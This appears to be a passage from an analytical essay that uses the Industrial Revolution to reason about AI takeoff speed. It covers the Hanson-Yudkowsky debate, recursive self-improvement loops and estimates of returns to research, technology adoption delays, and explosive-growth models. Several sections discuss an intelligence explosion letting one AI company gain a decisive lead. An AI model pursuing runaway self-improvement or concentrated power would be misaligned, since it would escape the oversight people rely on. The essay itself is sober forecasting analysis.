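A reply to the post defends the criterion with arithmetic. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output starts the year equal to human output and ends it three times as large. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was close to zero, so the economy had already roughly doubled by the time the year began. Growth in human output over those four years makes it a full doubling.

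The table works through this example, with human output growing by 3% a year.

| Year | AI's share of output at the start | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 52% |
| 5 | 49% | 100% |

In the first year of this scenario, the automated sector doubles every seven or eight months, but it is so small that total output grows by only 6%. Cotton was also too small at first to have a visible effect on British GDP, though it took decades to become large enough. In the scenario, world growth rises from 6% to 100% in five years, which still counts as a slow takeoff.

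If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, AI would be only 11% of output at the start of the first year in which the economy doubled. The economy would have grown by only 26% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. But tenfold growth every year is as smooth as threefold growth. Under these assumptions, the criterion mostly measures how fast the AI sector grows, with the dividing line at about 3.2-fold a year.

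The example also assumes that AI's output keeps its price, which cotton's did not.

### Hanson's imaginary tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought it could. Hanson, who compares industrialization with the move to farming in his work on growth modes, doubted it.

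Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them privately until it can enter and dominate most industries. He pointed out that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would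 have helped, because he thinks most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also compared how unequal the winners and losers of past transitions were. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the transitions to farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more easily, which let others copy the leaders.

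The history of cotton partly supports him. Ideas leaked quickly to Britain's neighbours, and France already had hundreds of mechanized mills in 1806, only 35 years after Arkwright began spinning at Cromford. No British mill owner took over the cotton trade, let alone the world economy. But Britain as a whole did gain a long lead, and more distant economies took much longer to transform. Japan's industrialization began about a century after Britain's.

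A lead also matters more when progress is faster. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that very fast progress could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and progress then becomes ten times as fast. If the rival stays six months behind, the gap now equals five years of progress at the old rate.

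Automation could also undermine the link Hanson draws between many small insights and many winners. In Britain, the small insights came from rival mills and workshops, and engineers carried them from one to another. Today only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, according to Chan and colleagues, but companies could run enough copies of a capable system to do the work of millions more. Even if Hanson is right that progress needs a large community, that community could be made up of copies running in one company's data centres.

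### Hanson's much faster next mode

Hanson expected fast growth even though he doubted there would be a single winner. In his fit, the farming economy doubled about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming one. If the next mode brought a similar speedup, the doubling time for world output would fall from his industrial figure of 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days, in line with his published forecasts of days or weeks.

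The result depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If one starts with an economy growing by 3% a year, which doubles in about 23 years, the same two factors give a doubling time of five to eight weeks. Two factors are also very little to extrapolate from, especially when the figures for the hunting economy are so weak.

Hanson expected growth to be far faster than at any time during the Industrial Revolution, and he expected the gains to go to many competitors. Someone could accept either prediction without the other.

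### Industry or human evolution?

When Hanson discussed past bursts of rapid improvement, Yudkowsky replied that a list including farming and industry "is the wrong list, really", because farming sets too low a standard. Hunters, farmers and mill owners all had essentially the same brains. An AI that redesigned AI would change the mind that does the inventing, so he preferred to compare it with the evolution of humans, whose brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

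He put most weight on cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again, and on what he called "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He thought these explained why human brains took over while Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

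Yudkowsky is largely right that industrialization happened without better minds. Hardly anyone attributes British growth between 1600 and 1870 to better brains, and most of the increase in schooling came after growth had sped up. Yet growth in GDP per head rose from almost nothing to about 1% a year. This could be a reason to expect more from better minds, since unchanged ones achieved so much. But coal, canals, markets and mill buildings also contributed much of the growth, and an AI would need time to build their equivalents however clever it was.

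The comparison with evolution also has problems. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, and in Hanson's fit the hunting economy took 224,000 years to double. Better brains therefore produced almost no economic growth for most of the time people had them. Yudkowsky could fairly respond that early humans had to discover everything themselves, whereas an AI starts with what people have already written down. But then the timing of human evolution doesn't help predict the timing of AI takeoff.

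Evolution is more useful for thinking about how large a gap could open between a leading AI company and its rivals. Chimpanzees could not copy human inventions the way French mill owners could copy British ones. Hanson's comparison to the Industrial Revolution is therefore the better one if rivals can reproduce a leading system with a few months' work, while Yudkowsky's comparison to evolution is better if the leader's AI makes discoveries that rivals can neither obtain nor understand.

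On the narrower question of how long new methods take to change production, industrialization is a better guide than human evolution because it involved companies, workers and machines, though each is still a single case.

### Two decades or a century

People who accept the industrial comparison still have to decide whether to measure the transition in years or in doublings of the economy. A transition that lasted as many years as Britain's would take about a century, while one that lasted a single doubling of the economy at today's growth rate would take about two decades. The table applies both methods to British total GDP, which doubled about every 116 years before 1781 and grew fastest in 1857.

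| Start of Britain's transition | Length in years | Length today if doublings matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1781 | 76 | about 15 years |
| 1760 | 97 | about 20 years |
| 1600 | 257 | about 52 years |

Counting in doublings makes sense if a transition is slow because people must accumulate things that a growing economy produces faster, such as machines, scientific results and experience with new methods. Britain's railways, for example, needed an enormous amount of capital, which a faster-growing economy could have supplied sooner.

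Counting in years makes more sense if the delays come from people and institutions. British cotton-spinning firms took two generations to learn how to manage their workers, and there is no obvious reason why doubling GDP would have halved that time. AI faces similar delays, such as public hearings and lawsuits, which faster computers don't shorten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

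A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses doublings to translate the acceleration around 1700 into modern terms. American output would double in 15 years, roughly the fastest it ever has, and then double again in 7. A cautious observer would start to think that a new growth mode might have begun only at the end of the second doubling, after 22 years. The commenter thinks the point of no return would already have passed by then.

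One could also count doublings of something other than world output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The transition from 1781 to 1857 spanned about two-thirds of a doubling of world output. If AI computing capacity is the relevant measure instead, an equivalent transition would take less than five months. Estimates based on the same British history can therefore range from a few months to over 250 years, depending on the starting date and the conversion. It is plausible that research inside AI companies would move at a pace closer to that of computing capacity, while hospitals, farms and courts would take closer to the historical number of calendar years to reorganize. We can't tell from the industrial record alone how much a takeoff would depend on each.

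### Is AI progress smooth so far?

Direct measurements of AI are more useful for this question than any historical analogy. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues report that the score has risen by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the computing power used in training, across many orders of magnitude. Their estimate implies about 4.5 points per doubling, or 15 per tenfold increase.

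Successive models also have similar scores. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That looks like small steps adding up quickly. If algorithms had not become more efficient, a 16-point gain would have needed roughly twelve times as much computing power.

This is fairly good evidence that progress has been continuous on average. It is weaker evidence about particular abilities, because a single skill can improve suddenly without showing up in an overall score, much as the break in cotton yarn didn't show up in British GDP. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that data on the computing power used to train models since 2024 are scarce. Past continuity also doesn't rule out a sharp acceleration if AI systems begin to do most of the research themselves.

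### When does a feedback loop accelerate?

AI systems already help to build their successors, but observers disagree about how much this matters. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some people see the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others see something as ordinary as replacing paper with spreadsheets. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies.

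Part of the confusion comes from people using the same terms differently. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains why a feedback loop alone isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of the total research done so far takes less time than the one before, which depends on the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define these returns as 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of AI software,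 and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much research as the last. With returns of 2, there is four times as much AI labour, so the next doubling takes half as long. With returns of 1, each doubling takes the same time, and growth is fast but steady. With returns of 0.5, AI labour grows by only 41%, so each doubling takes 41% longer and growth slows. The logic resembles Kremer's account of world history, with copies of software in place of extra people.

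### What current estimates imply

Today AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition with three parts. Progress can keep accelerating, without any growth in human labour or computing power, if:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They put the first part at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch index against computing power. The second part must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise effective research effort by more than about 15%.

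Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this increase over the 16 points gained since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, and get a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions, and that faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion when experiments still need computing power. On these numbers, AI speeds up its own development, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

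Cunningham and colleagues admit that the result is fragile. The 9% is an average, and the latest systems may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Chan and colleagues are more worried. Dong reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article on their paper, that they cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. With Cunningham and colleagues' other figures unchanged, putting 1.2 into their condition gives 0.68, below the threshold, while 1.9 gives 1.07, just above it. Whether the loop is already strong enough depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing estimates rest on flawed data and that only experiments are likely to settle the matter.

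If AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay that high, Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that they think this explosion hasn't started but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. They also list obstacles, including shortages of data and computing power, and the three months or more it takes to train a large model. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* reports that they call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

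Their strongest sign of change is Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is a company's account of its own work, and AI's share of tasks can differ from its share of progress. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, the remaining three-quarters may still limit the overall pace.

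### An acceleration that stalls or stays narrow

A loop can also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training an AI system takes two one-hour steps, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as fast cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, but making it infinitely fast would save only another six minutes. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". English GDP per head had one in the late seventeenth century, although the causes were different. METR's researchers don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

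AI could also get rapidly better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as improving code, without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI research could then speed up tenfold while world output kept growing by about 3% a year. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but the takeoff would not yet count as fast or slow by Christiano's criterion, because world output would not have doubled within four years or within one.

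## The Industrial Revolution in forecasts of how soon AI will raise economic growth

AI systems could keep improving quickly and still take decades to raise economic growth. Steam added almost nothing to British growth until about sixty years after Watt's patent, and some economists and computer scientists expect a similar delay with AI. Others argue that growth rose once coal and steam freed production from the limits of land, and that it could rise again if AI frees production from the limits of human labour.

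### The dynamo and the computer

The economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked for an explanation in the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to the history website HNN's account of David's work.

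Factory buildings caused much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed, with workshops stacked on several floors around it. Owners who only replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, which was hard to justify while the old one still made money.

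Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam in Britain and about 40 years for electricity in the United States, counting from the first commercial generating stations.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, spread widely and leave a lot of room for improvement. Crafts compared how much steam added to British growth in output per worker with how much computers, software and telecoms equipment added in the United States.

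| Technology | Period | Contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 (its peak) | 0.41 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Computers were already adding more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever had. Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why people expected so much of them. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which raises computing's measured contribution to growth, but by less than 0.2 points on his rough estimate.

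In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) concludes that societies have become better at using new technology. He expects that, if computing is a guide, AI will affect productivity faster than earlier technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth enthusiasts predict.

The comparison between computers and steam is convincing, but three technologies are too few to establish a trend, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date. Steam's delay is much longer if one counts from Newcomen's engine, and the computer's is also longer if one counts from before 1974, since firms had been buying computers for more than twenty years by then. If the delay halves each time, from 80 years to 40, 20 and then 10, AI would start to matter in the early 2030s counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but it should have mattered by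 2022 counting from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods of recognizing images.

Forecasters also have to estimate how long AI's effect on growth will last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. They ask whether AI will instead be more like the dynamo or the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects. The economist Paul Krugman thinks forecasters rely too heavily on the example of electrification. He points to the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early, and to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies.

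### AI as a "normal" technology

The best-known version of the argument from delays is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into four steps. Researchers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Better models speed up only the early steps. American air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

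Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If people use AI for 2% of their hours and get 25% more done in them, total output rises by 0.5%.

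*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is like past technologies. This is a good objection, because a slow start can also come before a sudden rise. Steam's contribution to growth, for example, rose tenfold between 1800–30 and 1830–50, once railways arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger when it relies on the causes of delay, such as regulation, than when it relies on how little people have used AI so far.

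### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Earlier technologies were delayed by slow work such as redesigning mills for steam engines and teaching owners how to run them, which people had to do themselves. AI might shorten this work, because AI systems can write the software that connects them to a company's records and can show new users how to use them.

How much AI can shorten the delay depends on how much of the work of adoption it can speed up. Suppose adoption would normally take 40 years, as it did with electricity, and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast. Adoption would then take 22 years. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work by the same factor, adoption would take less than eight years.

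Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the limits lie outside the technology, so even AI that improved itself could not remove them. They find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the real obstacle is a regulation or an approval. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more work without any added benefit to society. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

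New companies could get around some of these obstacles, much as better cotton mills in France replaced most of the bad early ones. An accountant could build a new firm around AI, but starting a new hospital or court is much harder.

### From land to labour

The argument from substitution builds on the model that Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, in which wages and population could rise together after 1760 largely because coal and steam made production less dependent on land. In support of this, the economists Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield accounted for a large part of European city growth, but only after 1750.

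Labour now limits growth in a similar way, because a richer economy can build more machines but doesn't automatically have more workers. A simple model shows why replacing workers could matter so much:

output = technology × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Doubling capital alone raises output by 32%. If AI let machines do every job, doubling capital would double output, and the economy could keep growing through investment alone:

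growth of output = share of income invested ÷ capital per unit of output − depreciation

This is Rostow's investment arithmetic with wear and tear included. Suppose people invest 25% of income, capital is worth three years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Output then grows by 3.3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. Replacing workers would therefore not be enough to cause explosive growth. For output to grow by 30% a year at the same rate of investment, capital could be worth only about 0.7 years of output, so each dollar of capital would have to produce roughly four times as much.

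British history supports the idea that escaping a limit can raise growth, but not that it happens quickly. Land's share of national income fell from about 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Steam engines still did little of the country's work around 1800, although some versions of the argument credit them with a rapid escape at that time. British GDP growth eventually rose to nearly four times its old rate. The same proportional increase today would take world growth from 3% to about 12%.

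Labour receives about 60% of national income, nearly three times the share British landowners received in 1770, so doing without labour would have a larger effect than doing without land. But labour is used for many more kinds of work than land is, so it would probably be harder to replace.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks whether, before 2100, world output could grow by more than 30% a year, which he calls explosive growth. At 30% a year, output would double in about 2.6 years.

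His main argument, like Kremer's account of world history, is that more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. This feedback ended in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. If AI could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

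This argument depends partly on the very old estimates of population and output that Garfinkel distrusts. But Davidson also draws on models designed for the past century, many of which produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. He adds that growth rates have risen before, so 120 years of steady growth do not rule out another rise.

Economists in the survey he considers most relevant disagreed. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in world income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organizers showed them growth figures only for 1900–2000 and did not mention advanced AI or ask about explosive growth. The economists rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average.

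Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. He gives about 75% probability to models in which ideas get harder to find, so growth depends on an ever larger number of researchers. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, these models imply slower economic growth unless AI makes up for the shortfall in researchers.

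### Tasks that AI can't do

Even very capable AI might leave some tasks to people. Kishtainy's examples are poaching eggs, cutting hair and comforting toddlers at a day-care centre. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests of whether computing was leading towards unlimited growth and found that most of the conditions for such growth were far from met.

How much these tasks hold back the total depends on how easily AI's output can replace them (the elasticity of substitution). If the elasticity is 0.5:

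output = 1 ÷ (*b* ÷ *x* + (1 − *b*) ÷ *z*)

Here *b* is the share of tasks that AI does, *x* is the factor by which the number of those tasks completed rises, and *z* is the corresponding factor for the tasks people still do. The table shows total output, which starts at 1, when AI does half of all tasks (*b* = 0.5) and people complete the same number of the remaining tasks as before (*z* = 1).

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 1,000 times as much |
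|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can at most double, however good AI becomes. A thousand times as many legal documents are of little use if a court still hears the same number of cases. With an elasticity of 2, people can largely replace scarce things with plentiful ones.

The limit is less strict if workers can change jobs. If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the remaining half of the tasks, people can do twice as much of them, and output can rise fourfold. That would be growth of only 3.5% a year if it took forty years, but 32% a year if it took five, enough to meet Davidson's definition while it lasted. Output can therefore rise quickly even if bottlenecks limit how far it rises. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 analysis of AI research allows for temporary "growth spurts" of this kind.

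Bottlenecks can also disappear. The spinning jenny made yarn cheaper, so manufacturers needed more weavers, and weavers' wages rose. Power looms later took over the weaving, and Engels found hand-loom weavers working 18-hour days for collapsing pay. Kishtainy also describes Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's argument that new technologies create new tasks for people as well as taking over old ones. This helped wages grow in the twentieth century, but it also means that some future bottlenecks may be jobs that don't exist yet.

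### What the figures show so far

Software development already seems to have a bottleneck. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This would happen if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The typical rise in coding was probably below 180%, which would make coding a larger share of the work and raise the 56% limit.

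Business adoption of AI is growing, but not as fast as a sudden break would imply. The share of American firms that use AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profits did not rise.

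Some AI companies are growing much faster than the cotton industry ever did. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This growth makes one of the objections Davidson listed to his own case in 2021, that no part of the economy was growing explosively, much weaker.

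The two companies' combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output. Even if all of it were new output from the past year, it would have added 0.1 percentage points to world growth, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, because a business that pays for AI adds to GDP only if it uses the AI to produce something more valuable. In December 2025, Kishtainy described AI's contribution to productivity as modest.

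Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s either, but this is weak evidence about whether AI can replace workers. Even if every dollar the two companies earned had come out of wages, labour's share of world income would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points. Bottlenecks could also keep the share from falling, because people pay more for tasks that only humans can do.

It would be more useful to know how much of the money spent on AI ends up as wages. An AI company may have few employees, but it also pays for chips, electricity and data centres, which all require workers. If it spends 20% of its revenue on its own staff and 80% on suppliers, and half of the suppliers' income ultimately goes to wages, labour gets 60% of the total, about the same as in the economy as a whole. Nobody seems to have carefully measured the share for AI. If it fell steadily while AI's share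 of the economy grew, the argument from substitution would become much stronger.

### What each reading implies for AI

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but argues that AI could also be revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labour. Both can be true, because a technology can spread slowly for years before it removes an old limit on growth. The table shows what different readings of British history would imply for AI, and what else one would have to assume to draw each conclusion.

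| Reading of the Industrial Revolution | What it would imply for AI | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Growth changed within a few decades | AI raises growth within a few decades | AI improves many industries at about the same time |
| Growth accelerated over a century or more | Growth rises gradually over generations | People and institutions set the pace, and they adapt no faster than before |
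| New technologies take decades to affect the whole economy | AI adds little to growth for years | AI can't do most of the work of its own adoption |
| The delays have become shorter | AI raises growth within a decade or two | The pattern from steam, electricity and computers continues |
| Fast-growing industries start too small to move the average | AI companies boom well before national growth rises | AI keeps growing quickly, and its prices don't fall too fast |
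| Growth rose as production became less dependent on land | Growth rises sharply as production becomes less dependent on labour | AI becomes a large part of the economy, and it and its suppliers need few workers |
| Industrialization was part of a long feedback between people and ideas | Growth above 30% a year is possible this century | AI replaces human researchers, and new ideas don't become too hard to find |

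Several of these readings imply almost the same thing for the next year or two, but they could soon diverge. OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year since 2024. If total AI revenue tripled each year from 0.1% of world output, and all of it were new output, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and nearly 2 in the third. Growth that fast would be visible in national figures before 2030, far sooner than the history of steam or electricity would suggest. But if AI prices fall as quickly as the price of cotton cloth did, or businesses pay for AI without producing much more, AI companies could keep growing quickly while national growth hardly changes.
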